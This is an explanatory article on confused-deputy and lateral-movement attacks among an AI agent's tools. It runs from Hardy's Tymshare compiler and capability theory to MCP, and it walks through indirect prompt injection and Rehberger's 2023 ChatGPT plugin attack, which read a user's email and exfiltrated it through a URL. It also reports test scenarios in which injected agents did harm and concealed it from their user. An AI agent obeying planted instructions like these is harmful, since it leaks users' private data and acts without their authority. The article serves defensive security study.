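# Confused deputy and lateral movement attacks among an AI agent's tools

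## How agents use tools, and whose permissions they act with

An AI agent is a language model in a program that lets it choose and call tools over several steps. Tools are functions that do things such as read email, query a database or run a command. An agent often has several tools, each with its own permissions, which usually come from the person or company the agent works for. Text or code that enters through one tool can lead the agent to act through another, using that other tool's permissions.

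"Confused deputy" and "lateral movement" are computer security terms that predate AI agents. A confused deputy is a program led by someone without its authority into using that authority for them. The name comes from a 1970s compiler that wrote to a billing file its users weren't allowed to change. Lateral movement means using one compromised component's access to reach others. Intruders have long done this in office networks, for instance by moving from a clerk's laptop to a file server the laptop could log into.

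Most of what follows uses one harmless example. The secretary of a walking club has an AI assistant with a web reader, a mailbox and a file store. The secretary asks it to plan Sunday's outing by looking up the museum's opening hours, checking the mailbox to see who is coming, and saving a plan in the club's folder.

### The agent loop

The model inside this assistant cannot open a web page or a mailbox. "The model never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers. It produces text, and some of that text is a request which the surrounding program carries out. The work goes round in a loop:

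1. The program sends the model the secretary's request together with a definition of each tool: its name, a description in ordinary language, and the inputs it takes.
2. The model replies with a structured request, here the name of the web reader and the address of the museum's site.
3. The program runs the web reader and collects the page.
4. The program sends the model the whole exchange so far, now with the text of the page added.
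5. The model either requests another call, such as a search of the mailbox, and the program returns to step 3, or it writes its final answer.

The model's provider runs the loop for some tools. Anthropic, for example, executes web searches on its own servers, and the model may search several times before the developer's program receives anything.

The model reads tool descriptions as part of its input. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that the company inserts tool definitions into the system message, which normally holds the developer's own instructions. Whoever writes a tool's description can therefore write to the model, and tool poisoning attacks exploit this by placing instructions in the description.

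Each tool's result is added to the model's context, the text it works from at each step. By the time the assistant searches the mailbox, the context holds the secretary's request, three tool descriptions and the museum's page. The model uses all of this to choose its next call. An agent that ignored results would be of little use, since the opening hours on the page should affect the meeting time in the plan. But nothing in the loop stops the page from affecting other parts of the task too.

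### Host, client and server

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. In July 2026, the MCP project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

MCP divides the work among a host, servers and clients. The host is the application the user sees, which in our example is the assistant. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, either on the user's computer or over the network. For each server, the host creates a client, a small component that talks only to that server. The secretary's file store might come from a server on the secretary's laptop, and the mailbox from one that a mail company runs.

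To keep servers apart, the Model Context Protocol's architecture document specifies that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The host keeps the full history and combines the context from all its clients. The mail company's server therefore never receives the museum's page, which protects against a server built to collect data from other servers. This separation does much less against text written to influence the model, because the model is on the host's side, where the context is combined.

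Whoever builds the host application largely decides what happens inside it. The Model Context Protocol covers the exchange of context and does not dictate how an application uses its model or manages what the model reads. The tools page of its specification states that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a call, but in technical standards "SHOULD" marks a recommendation. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from the security company Semgrep, points out that an application can approve calls automatically and still comply, and that users can turn off the approval prompts.

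### Where the credentials sit

The model itself runs nothing, so in practice a call uses the permissions of whatever credential the program attaches to it. An agent working in a web browser can use the sites where its user is logged in. Other tools rely on an access token, a string a program presents to a service to prove what it may do there. The secretary probably granted one by clicking "Allow" once through OAuth, the standard by which a user lets one program act on an account at another service. Developers also keep long-lived keys in configuration files, and any tool that can read those files can read the keys.

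A model can use a credential without seeing it. According to Anthropic, the model receives a tool's definition and results but never the code behind it, so a token in that code stays out of the model's context. This protects the token from being repeated in an answer, but an attacker who can get the model to make the right tool call can use the token's permissions without stealing it.

The credential also determines what a call can access, which is often far more than the task requires. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis at Brown University (Ntousakis, 2026), describes an MCP server for GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. The user supplies one key, and the server can then access every project the key permits, even when the user asks about only one.

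Under the Model Context Protocol specification, each request carries credentials, and a server may limit the tools it lists to those the credentials allow. This helps separate one user from another, but it cannot separate a call the secretary wanted from one that a web page prompted, because both carry the secretary's token. Semgrep makes the same complaint about OAuth generally, saying that it checks whether a user may use a server but not whether an operation triggered by a particular piece of text should touch a particular resource.

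### Indirect prompt injection

Suppose the museum's page has a comment section, where someone has asked any AI assistant reading it to email the visitor's plans to the café next door. The secretary never scrolls that far, but the web reader returns the whole page. If the model complies, the café gets an email from the secretary's address, even though the commenter has no login to the mailbox and has not broken into anything.

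This is indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content the agent reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The assistant has become a confused deputy because it is using the secretary's authority to carry out a stranger's instructions.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form on a website and the database executes them. Developers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database treats whatever the visitor typed as data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent defence. He writes that a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text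 so far, with no built-in difference between an instruction and a piece of data. Developers can train a model to give priority to its user, or mark outside text as outside text, and both measures make an attack less likely to succeed. On his view, though, some risk will remain because the underlying technology still doesn't make that distinction, which makes an agent an "inherently confusable deputy".

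The usual measure of the risk is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's aim. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one scenario the agent was sorting email, and a successful attack made it mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary. Like this one, most scenarios required the agent to do the harm and then give its user an answer that showed no sign of it.

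The contestants had an easier task than a real attacker would, because they could see the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the contestants' success rates as an upper bound for attacks within a single turn. But a real attacker may be able to try many times. Attempts are not quite independent, but if they were, a hundred attempts with a 0.5 per cent chance each would give about a 39 per cent chance of at least one success.

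Newer models resist prompt injection better. According to Anthropic figures reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and the success rate after 15 attempts in a test by the security firm Gray Swan was 2.0 per cent, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. The competition's percentages are not directly comparable with these because it divided successes by all attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes that model as the company's most robust so far on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

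An attack's success depends on the channel through which the planted text arrives as well as on the model. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark from May, found that attacks by email succeeded in 2 to 20 per cent of cases, depending on the model, while attacks through a group chat worked against all the models tested. *LivePI* attributes this at least partly to how the agent handled chat content, which is the responsibility of the developers who write the program around the model. Criminals have started to attempt such attacks. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found fraudulent emails aimed at both the human recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

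### What three tools can do together

Taken one at a time, the secretary's tools look modest.

| Tool | What it may do alone | Who can write what it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Web reader | Fetch public pages | Anyone with a website, or a comment on one |
| Mailbox | Read the secretary's mail and send mail in the secretary's name | Anyone who knows the address |
| File store | Read and change the club's documents | The secretary and anyone who shares the folder |

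The web reader has no access to private data, and the file store, which holds the members' addresses and phone numbers, cannot send them anywhere. When one agent has both of these tools and can also send email, two risks arise that do not appear in any row of the table. A comment on a public page can determine which document the agent opens and to whom it mails the contents. The comment can also be saved in a file and return to the agent's context weeks later, when the secretary asks about something else.

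Semgrep describes this as an accumulation of authority, in which a program connected to several servers holds all of their permissions and an injection in any data source can trigger any of the tools. The number of paths between tools grows faster than the number of tools. There are six ways for one tool's output to shape a call to another when a program has three tools, and 380 when it has 20. OpenAI suggests that developers offer a model fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn to improve accuracy.

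Reviewing each permission separately misses this, and it also misses changes over time. In *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to permissions that stay fixed while the agent's trustworthiness varies with what it has just read. Their example is permission to read email, which lets an agent summarise meeting notes but also collect password reset links. The secretary's assistant could be trusted with the mailbox at the start of the task. It may no longer be trustworthy after reading the comment section, but nothing in the loop checks for this.

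One remedy, which David C commends, is a rule that came out of an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. Under this rule, the assistant would lose access to the mailbox and the file store when it opened the museum's page, because the public has no right to either. The café would get no email, and the secretary would get no plan, at least not from one agent in one run. This is a problem because the outing is an ordinary request that needs public text and private data in the same piece of work.

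### Three routes between tools

These attacks have moved from one tool or account to another in three ways, and a single incident can involve more than one.

The comment on the museum's page works by influencing which tool calls the agent chooses to make. The planted text enters the context, the model generates a tool call, and the program executes it. The agent has permission to make each of these calls.

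Attackers can also exploit services or files shared on one computer. A developer may treat any request from the same machine as safe, including requests to localhost, the address programs use to reach services on their own computer. Settings files raise a similar problem because one program may change settings that another later uses. In these cases, an attacker may not need to manipulate the model at all. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that the firm Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's assistant for the Chrome browser. The assistant began certain built-in tasks when its user clicked, but did not check that the click came from a person. Another extension in the same browser could fake a click and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. The assistant would do this silently if the user had turned on the mode that lets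 it act without asking.

The last route is through stolen credentials, since many access tokens work for whoever presents them. A thief who copied the secretary's token from the company that runs the mailbox server could read the club's mail from another country, even with the assistant switched off. The theft doesn't involve the model, so even a model that resisted every injection would not prevent it.

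## The Tymshare compiler: the first confused deputy and the capability answer

The term "confused deputy" comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) presents the account as "a nearly true story", with inessential details changed, and dates the accident to about eleven years earlier.

### The lost billing file

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. It was stored in a directory called SYSX. A customer could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's programmers wanted to know which language features people used, so they made the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

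SYSX also contained BILL, the file with the billing information. One customer learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler requested that the operating system open BILL for writing, and the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a licence for SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing records, and Tymshare lost them. Hardy does not say whether the customer meant any harm.

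Hardy considers several ways for the compiler to check the file name first, and finds problems with each. Refusing files outside the customer's own directory would block customers who had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Refusing everything in SYSX would block somebody with proper access who might want output there, and the directory did not yet have that name when the programmers wrote this part of the compiler. Refusing only BILL would leave other sensitive files in SYSX unprotected, and the programmers would have to change the compiler whenever they added one. In the mailing-list thread *Is this a confused deputy?* (2025), Alan Karp makes the related point that conventional systems give all files the same type, so nothing about BILL distinguishes it from a file meant for debugging output.

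The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the programmers gave the compiler its licence. To notice the problem, they would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote to a file. The operating system's rules were also getting worse, because each new clause that let programs open some class of files made safe programs unsafe, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs. When Hardy last wrote down the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

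Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. Customers lent the compiler their authority by running it, and the licence supplied the rest. The programmers meant the compiler to use the licence to write statistics and the customer's authority to write debugging output. But a request to open a file contained only the file's name, and the operating system granted it if either authority was enough.

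### One request, three designs

Least privilege limits the damage a confused deputy can do, but doesn't prevent it. In the original design, permission depended on which program made the request, and the compiler could write anywhere in the directory. Restricting it to STAT would have saved the billing records, but a customer could still have named STAT as the debugging file and destroyed the statistics. Hardy reminds readers who want to solve the problem without capabilities that STAT needs protection too. A deputy needs some authority of its own to do its job, and it can misuse whatever authority it has.

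Tymshare instead added a system call, a request that programs make to the operating system, that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use. The compiler would open STAT under its own licence and the debugging file under the customer's authority, so a customer who named BILL as the debugging file would be refused. This worked for the compiler, but some of Tymshare's other programs soon needed more than two authorities. Tymshare also had permissions for things other than files, and the programmers found no obvious way to extend the call to those.

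Hardy's preferred design uses capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both name a resource and grant the right to use it. The compiler would permanently hold one for STAT. Customers would supply another for the file where they wanted debugging output, and the compiler would use it to write the output without ever handling a file name or checking a permission.

| Design | How the compiler asks to write statistics | How it asks to write debugging output | What happens if the customer chooses BILL |
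|---|---|---|---|
| Permission by program identity | Gives the name STAT | Gives the name the customer typed | The licence covers BILL, so the records are lost |
| Selecting one of two authorities | Gives the name STAT and selects the licence | Gives the typed name and selects the customer's authority | The operating system refuses |
| Capabilities | Uses its own capability for STAT | Uses the capability the customer handed over | The customer has no capability for BILL to hand over |

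Unix-like systems already contain something close to both the first design and the last. In *Paradigm Regained* (2003), Miller and Shapiro compare two commands for copying a file. The command cp receives two file names as text and must be able to open any file the user might name, so it needs all of the user's authority over files. The command cat can do the same job with access to only the two files if the shell, the program that reads the user's commands, opens them and passes them to cat already open. But Unix still runs cat with all of the user's authority, so the fact that cat needs less access provides no protection by itself.

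Hardy had feared that capabilities would fill a system's storage, but he reports that capability systems usually turned out smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. He gives no measurements, and he was by then senior architect at Key Logic, which had built KeyKOS, a capability-based operating system.

### Why a name should carry its permission

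Fifteen years later, *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) made the general argument against the common belief that capabilities and access control lists are two ways of recording the same thing. On that view, a system's permissions form a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file. An access control list stores a column with its file, and a capability system stores a row with its program.

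Miller and colleagues object that the table leaves out how a program refers to a file. If the system keeps permissions with the file, programs need a separate way to refer to it, usually a name, which anyone can type. A capability is a reference that carries the permission with it, so a program that holds one needs no separate name. Miller and colleagues call this property "no designation without authority", where designating a resource means indicating which one is meant.

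They also introduced the term ambient authority, for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compared it to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone entitled to pass. Unix programs open files this way, supplying a name but no credential. Because the program never indicates which authority it is using, it cannot reserve one authority for billing and another for the customer's output.

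Keys would make that separation possible. In Miller and colleagues' simplified version of the story, the compiler needs permission to write bills to BILL, so that permission can't be removed. With keys, the compiler could hold one key to BILL for billing and accept a separate key from the customer for debugging output. It would then be safe as long as it used each key for its intended purpose. A program that tried every key until one worked could still be confused.

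Capabilities remove the need to match keys with names, because a request to use a resource must include the right to use it. Miller and colleagues conclude that this prevents one common kind of confused deputy problem, in which a malicious party designates a resource it is not supposed to access. They rate the file permissions of Unix and Windows NT as dangerous in this respect, key-like systems as better and object capabilities as best. Object capabilities are references between the components of a program, and a component can pass a reference only to components it can already reach.

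A rival approach is to keep referring to resources by name and check who is asking. Spiessens (2007), in a doctoral thesis on safe cooperation between programs, points out that if one program passes a task to a second, and the second passes it to the deputy, it is unclear whose permissions to check. Checking the caller also cannot establish what the deputy will use its own authority for.

Spiessens ran into this problem on an ordinary Mac with Little Snitch, which prompts the user before a program connects to the internet. One prompt was for ssh, a program that other programs can call to make connections. Permanent approval would let any spyware connect through ssh, but approving each connection separately would mean guessing which program had called ssh and why. Spiessens gave permanent approval. An AI agent's approval prompts create the same difficulty if they name the tool but not the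 text that led to the call.

Capabilities do not automatically make a deputy safe. Spiessens modelled a customer, the customer's file, a deputy and the deputy's private file. He then used a search program to find which restrictions the deputy had to observe to avoid ever treating its private file as the customer's. Even with capabilities, the deputy had to observe seven restrictions, or four if its private file was certain to be passive storage. Some are obvious, such as not giving the private file to the customer. A less obvious one is that the deputy must not send the private file to itself, because it might then mistake its own message for a customer's request.

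### Attacks that capabilities do not stop

Spiessens's restrictions all concern who can obtain a reference. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk found a limit that careful handling of references cannot remove. They also give what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free from confused deputy attacks. The modern attacks they have in mind include cross-site request forgery, in which one web page makes a visitor's browser act on another site.

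Their definition concerns the places in storage that an attacker wants to change. Let r be one of these, and let V(c) be the content of r after the attacker has run some code c and the deputy has finished its work. The program is free from confused deputy attacks if, for every c and every such r, at least one of two conditions holds:

1. The attacker has no control over r: V(c) = V(c′) for any other code c′ the attacker could have run.
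2. The attacker does not need the deputy: there is some code c″ that, run alone with only the attacker's authority, would leave the same content V(c) in r.

An attack therefore occurs when the attacker influences r through the deputy and could not have produced the same content alone. In their version of the Tymshare story, the compiler writes the translated program to whatever file the customer names. If the customer names BILL, different programs leave different contents there, so the first condition fails. The customer cannot write to BILL directly, so the second fails too. Capabilities stop this attack because the customer has no reference to BILL to pass on.

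But an attacker doesn't need to name anything. Suppose the deputy holds a capability for a protected file and copies into it whatever a public file contains. The attacker can write 41 or 42 in the public file, and the deputy will copy that number into the protected file, where the attacker could not have written either one alone. Both conditions fail, although nobody obtained a capability improperly. Rajani and colleagues suggest that this could model SQL injection, with the web server as the deputy. In another of their examples, instead of copying, the deputy reads a true-or-false value that the attacker can set, then writes 41 if the value is true and 42 if it is false.

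Rajani and colleagues call the Tymshare case explicit designation, because the attacker supplies the reference to the file. In the other examples the designation is implicit, because the deputy already has the reference and the attacker influences what it writes there. Capabilities control who obtains a reference, but not where the values written through it come from.

Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities prevent every attack if the deputy's code and the initial contents of storage include no reference to anything the attacker wants to change but cannot change alone. They concede that this condition makes their language useless for almost all practical purposes. Hardy's compiler would not meet it if an attacker wanted to change the file STAT, because the compiler has to hold a capability for it.

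The compiler also shows why the definition needs an exception. Tymshare intended the statistics in STAT to depend on which features customers use in their programs, so every customer influences a file that customers may not write to. Rajani and colleagues discuss a similar case, a compiler that calculates its bill from the customer's source code. They let the programmer "endorse" a part of the deputy, declaring that it acts on outside input deliberately, and they leave that part out of the test. The test therefore depends on a person judging that a bill calculated from a customer's program is acceptable and a file copied from it is not.

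Provenance tracking is meant to stop the remaining attacks. It records which sources a value came from so that a rule can depend on them. Every value carries a label with the trust level of its least trusted source. Before the deputy writes to a protected file, the system checks the label and blocks the write if the attacker could have influenced the value.

The simpler version follows values as the program copies them. It catches the copied 42 but misses the true-or-false attack, because both 41 and 42 come from the deputy's own code. The full version also tracks decisions, so while the program runs a branch that depends on the attacker's value, the system treats everything the program writes as influenced by the attacker.

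| What the attacker controls | Ordinary permissions | Capabilities | Tracking copied values | Full tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which file the deputy writes to | Attack succeeds | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| The value the deputy copies | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Stopped | Stopped |
| A condition the deputy tests | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Stopped |

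Rajani and colleagues prove that full tracking prevents every attack their definition covers, whatever the deputy's code. It needs more computation at runtime than the simpler version, and it also blocks some harmless programs. In one of their examples, it stops a program that only tests a less trusted value before writing to a more trusted place, even though no attacker is involved.

### Whether Miller disagrees

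In July 2026, Karp asked in another mailing-list thread, *Confused deputy* (Karp, 2026), whether anyone had proved that confused deputies are impossible in a capability system. William Leslie replied that you can certainly build one by putting the deputy's capabilities in a table and letting the client choose an entry. Mark Miller, first author of the 2003 paper, answered that, loosely, a deputy that uses only capabilities for designation is not vulnerable. He called this a severe restriction that many normal deputies would not satisfy, although most of them would be safe in practice.

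Miller's statement is false by Rajani and colleagues' definition, because the attack succeeds even though the deputy that copies 42 refers to the protected file only by a capability. But Karp uses a narrower definition in the thread, in which a confused deputy "uses its permissions on a resource designated by somebody else". In the copying example, only the deputy designates the protected file, so it is not a confused deputy by Karp's definition, however bad the result.

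So the two positions differ over which failures count as confused deputies, not over how capabilities behave. Leslie's table counts as one under both definitions, and it fails Miller's condition because the client picks an entry without handing over a capability. The 2003 paper limited its strongest claim to cases where a malicious party designates the resource.

The wider definition is more useful to someone protecting a file, because the damage is the same whether an attacker chose the file's name or its contents. The narrower definition is useful for identifying the failures that switching from names to capabilities will fix. Miller also remarks that the attack "has nothing to do with confusing the deputy". This is true of the compiler, which did exactly what its programmers had written, but the claim is harder to defend for a language model.

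### A language model as the deputy

David C calls language models "inherently confusable", unlike deputies such as Hardy's, which he thinks developers can fix. Since some risk remains with a language model, he wants designers to limit the impact of an attack as well as its likelihood. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, that system may be a poor use for a language model.

He therefore advises designers to assume that an injection can, at worst, do whatever an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools could do. They should limit the agent's actions with ordinary code instead of only trying to keep malicious text away from the model. He warns against filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. He also recommends detailed logs, because attackers will probably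 need to refine an attack and failed tool calls may reveal their early attempts.

Much of Hardy's diagnosis fits the secretary's assistant. Its calls to the mailbox carry the secretary's token, no matter who prompted them. It can also become unsafe without any change to its existing code. An assistant that only summarises web pages cannot email anyone's plans to a café until somebody connects a mailbox. Similarly, the compiler's output code became dangerous when Tymshare added the licence.

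The analogy is weaker inside the program. Tymshare's compiler had one piece of code for writing statistics and another for writing debugging output. The programmers knew the purpose of each and lacked only a way to tell the operating system, so a new system call could help. A language model has no such separate pieces, because it generates each tool call from its whole context, including both the secretary's request and the comment on the museum's page. If the surrounding program let the model select an authority for each call, the comment could influence the selection too, and labeling each authority with its purpose would help only if the model followed the labels.

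An attacker can also make an agent do more than a Tymshare customer could make the compiler do. The customer could change where the compiler's output went but could not give it a different job. By placing a comment on a web page, an attacker can try to get the agent to do anything its tools allow. The same comment may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, whereas the compiler would have overwritten BILL every time.

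The two cases also differ in the role of the person running the program. At Tymshare, the customer who ran the compiler also named BILL, so using the customer's authority for the debugging file solved the problem. The secretary runs the assistant but is the victim of the comment. An email to the café needs only the secretary's authority, so Tymshare's second design would allow it.

Capabilities are more promising if ordinary code grants them before the model reads anything untrusted. Capability tokens for agents, such as AgentCap's, are based on this idea. For the Sunday outing, the program could give the assistant one capability to search the mailbox and another to write one new file in the club's folder, but none to send mail. The comment then couldn't cause an email to be sent, however the model interpreted it. It might still lead the model to put the wrong meeting time in the plan, which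 would be Rajani and colleagues' copying attack with a language model doing the copying.

Provenance tracking can block legitimate actions if it treats the model as a single step. Any part of the model's output may depend on any part of its context, so once the assistant had read the museum's page, a cautious tracker would label everything the assistant wrote as influenced by the comment. That would block the secretary's plan along with the attack. CaMeL, a defence for agents, tries to avoid this by tracking values outside the model.

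David C is therefore right that limiting impact matters more for language models, but he slightly overstates their contrast with classical deputies. Capabilities fix the problem Hardy described. To defend against the other attacks Rajani and colleagues found, even an ordinary program needs provenance tracking, which raises false alarms, and a programmer must judge which influences to allow.

### Whose authority is missing

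Writers on agents also disagree about what a confused deputy is, and here the disagreement affects which defence will work. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) narrowly defines a confused deputy attack as one in which a logged-in user asks for something that the agent may access but the user may not, and the agent provides it. In the paper's example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks for everyone's salaries from an agent that has access for administrative work.

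*Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026) gives a similar definition, with Hardy's compiler as the example. Let (o, r) be permission to perform operation o on resource r. A user U and a deputy D form a confused deputy case if U lacks (o, r), D has it, U sends D a request, and D performs o on r as a result.

Siu and colleagues classify the email to the café as indirect prompt injection. It is not a confused deputy attack under their definition because the secretary is allowed to send email. Their definition of indirect prompt injection requires that the instruction come from an unauthenticated source and that the action not serve the user's task. They include the second requirement because outside instructions are often legitimate. For example, a user who asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website wants it to use the oven temperature given there.

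Other writers include injected content in the definition. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of systems with several agents, describes a confused deputy as an agent that injected content manipulates into using its legitimate authority for the attacker's goal: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." David C and the trade publication SC World also use the term this way, and SC World compares Hardy's compiler to a language model with access to a company's database, email and payments.

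The disagreement is over who counts as the requester, U in Gallo's definition. If U is the secretary, the café email fails the first condition, because the secretary has the permission. If U is the commenter, the email meets every condition, as long as a comment on a web page counts as a request to the agent. The wider usage treats the commenter as the requester, which keeps the central point of Hardy's story, that a program used its authority for someone who lacked it.

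A practical advantage of the narrow definition is that a system can test for it just by looking up whether the user has the permission, without knowing why the agent acted. An agent that ran every database query with the employee's own permissions could not reveal the salaries. To recognise an injection under Siu and colleagues' definition, a system must identify which input caused the action, which they note has to be inferred from the workings of a neural network. Running the agent with the user's permissions therefore reliably solves the employee's case, but it doesn't help the secretary, whose permissions already cover the harmful email.

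Gallo proposes a stricter form of that remedy for requests that pass through several programs. He accepts that capabilities rule out Hardy's case, where everything happens in one step. But over several steps, a program may hold credentials from different jobs and use one that has nothing to do with the current request. Under his scheme, each step must show that it continues the one before, and the authority it carries cannot grow. If C₀ is the authority granted with the original request and Cᵢ is the authority at step i, then Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ, so no step can use a permission missing from C₀.

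How much this would help the secretary depends on C₀. If C₀ covered reading mail but not sending it, the café would receive nothing. If the secretary had asked the assistant to email the plan to the members, C₀ would have to include sending mail, and the comment could include an instruction to add another recipient. Gallo's rule would block that recipient only if C₀ also specified who could receive the email.

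One of Siu and colleagues' own examples fits neither their definition of a confused deputy nor their definition of indirect prompt injection. A user asks an agent to order ingredients for dinner, and text on the recipe page tells it which of the user's payment methods to use. The first definition doesn't apply because the user is entitled to use that payment method, and the second doesn't apply because paying serves the user's task. Their discussion calls the example a security violation, but their formula's clause on unauthenticated sources permits it, because that clause allows outside instructions whenever the action serves the task. Yet few agent examples are closer to what happened at Tymshare, since in both cases someone without authority over a resource named it and a program with that authority used it.

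## ChatGPT plugins in 2023: a web page that could read email

In May 2023, an attack very similar to the hypothetical comment on the museum's page worked on ChatGPT. The security researcher Johann Rehberger put instructions on a web page. When a user asked ChatGPT to read the page, it fetched the user's latest email and sent a summary to a server the attacker chose. OpenAI has since retired the plugins that made this possible.

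### What a plugin could do

Plugins were an early form of the tools that agents now reach through MCP. OpenAI's launch announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*, lists the travel site Expedia and Zapier, which connects online services, among the first companies to build one. Users chose which plugins to enable at the start of a conversation, and the model received the documentation for all the enabled plugins in one context.

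Before the launch, OpenAI's testers found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injection and send fraudulent emails. OpenAI therefore limited its own browsing plugin to GET requests, which retrieve pages from a server, and ruled out operations such as submitting forms. It expected this to reduce some risks but not eliminate them.

A GET request can still send information out, because the server receives the requested URL. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log these URLs, so an attacker who gets a model to request a URL containing private data can read it in the log.

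### From the page to the mailbox and out again

Rehberger's first result was fairly harmless. His earlier post, *ChatGPT Plugins*, showed that text on a web page could make ChatGPT search for flights through the Expedia plugin. A Tom's Hardware journalist reproduced this in *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More*, using a doctored copy of one of the site's articles. ChatGPT summarised the article correctly and then, without the user's confirmation, started planning a trip from Seattle to Hawaii.

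To show a more serious effect, Rehberger needed a plugin with access to private data. Zapier's plugin could read a user's email, Google Drive and Slack messages once the user granted it access, typically through OAuth. He used WebPilot, a browsing plugin, to read web pages. Simon Willison (2023), in *19th May 2023*, called the result the first working demonstration he had seen of an injection stealing private data through ChatGPT plugins. Rehberger at first published only a screenshot and later described the sequence in *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* on his blog, Embrace The Red.

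| Step | What happened | Permission used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker put instructions on a web page | The attacker's own ability to write there |
| 2 | The user asked ChatGPT to read the page, and WebPilot fetched it | Access to the public web |
| 3 | ChatGPT followed the instructions and asked Zapier for the latest email | The access to Gmail that the user had granted to Zapier |
| 4 | ChatGPT summarised the email and put the summary into a web address | None, because this step only produced text |
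| 5 | WebPilot requested the address, and the attacker's server received the summary | Access to the public web |

Only the third step used a permission that the attacker lacked. Zapier allowed the request because the user had installed the plugin to let ChatGPT read email. Rehberger calls ChatGPT a confused deputy, and the term fits ChatGPT as well as it fits Hardy's compiler.

The last step matters for the secretary's assistant because its web reader could send the members' phone numbers to anyone with a website, even if the assistant had no permission to send mail and so could not email the café. A tool that fetches public pages can also send data, even though its permissions look the most limited of the three.

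### Forged requests in browsers and in agents

Rehberger named the attack "cross plugin request forgery" after cross-site request forgery, an older attack on web browsers. Suppose the secretary logs in to the club's bank and then opens an unrelated page in the same browser. That page can make the browser send the bank a request to transfer money. According to *Cross Site Request Forgery (CSRF)*, published by the web security organisation OWASP, browsers automatically attach any credentials they hold for a site, including the session cookie, a piece of data that identifies a logged-in user. The bank therefore receives the secretary's cookie with the forged request and cannot tell that request from a real one.

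MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*, a reference page for web developers, lists three conditions for the attack. The site must let a request change something, identify the sender only by cookies, and require nothing in the request that an attacker couldn't predict. Developers can remove the last condition by putting a fresh random value in each form and rejecting requests without it. Another site's page can make the browser send a request, but it normally cannot read the original site's form to find the value.

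Forged browser requests are mainly useful for making changes, such as transferring money, buying something or resetting a password, because the attacker can't see the response. If the unrelated page made the browser ask for the club's bank statement, the bank would send it to the secretary's browser, and the attacker would never see it. OWASP notes an exception in which the attacker logs the victim in to an account the attacker controls and later collects whatever the victim enters there.

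Rehberger stressed in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* that letting an agent read data is risky too. Zapier returned the email to ChatGPT, which had the attacker's instructions in the same context and another plugin that could send the contents out. Requiring confirmation only before Zapier sent or deleted mail would not have prevented the May 2023 attack, because Zapier only had to read it.

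The random value in the bank's form would also be a weaker defence here. It protects the bank because the attacker's page cannot read the form, but an agent can read whatever its tools return. If a plugin returned a secret value and required it in the next request, the model could supply it, and the value would not show whether the user or a web page had prompted the request.

### Zapier's confirmation and the removal of Chat with Code

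Zapier responded promptly by requiring the user to confirm requests through an authenticated step outside the chat, which ChatGPT could not complete on the user's behalf. Rehberger explains that if confirming had meant opening a link in the conversation, the injected instructions could have told ChatGPT to open it. OWASP similarly warns web developers that splitting a transaction into several steps does not prevent request forgery if the attacker can predict each step. Zapier's confirmation still relied on the user to notice an unwanted request.

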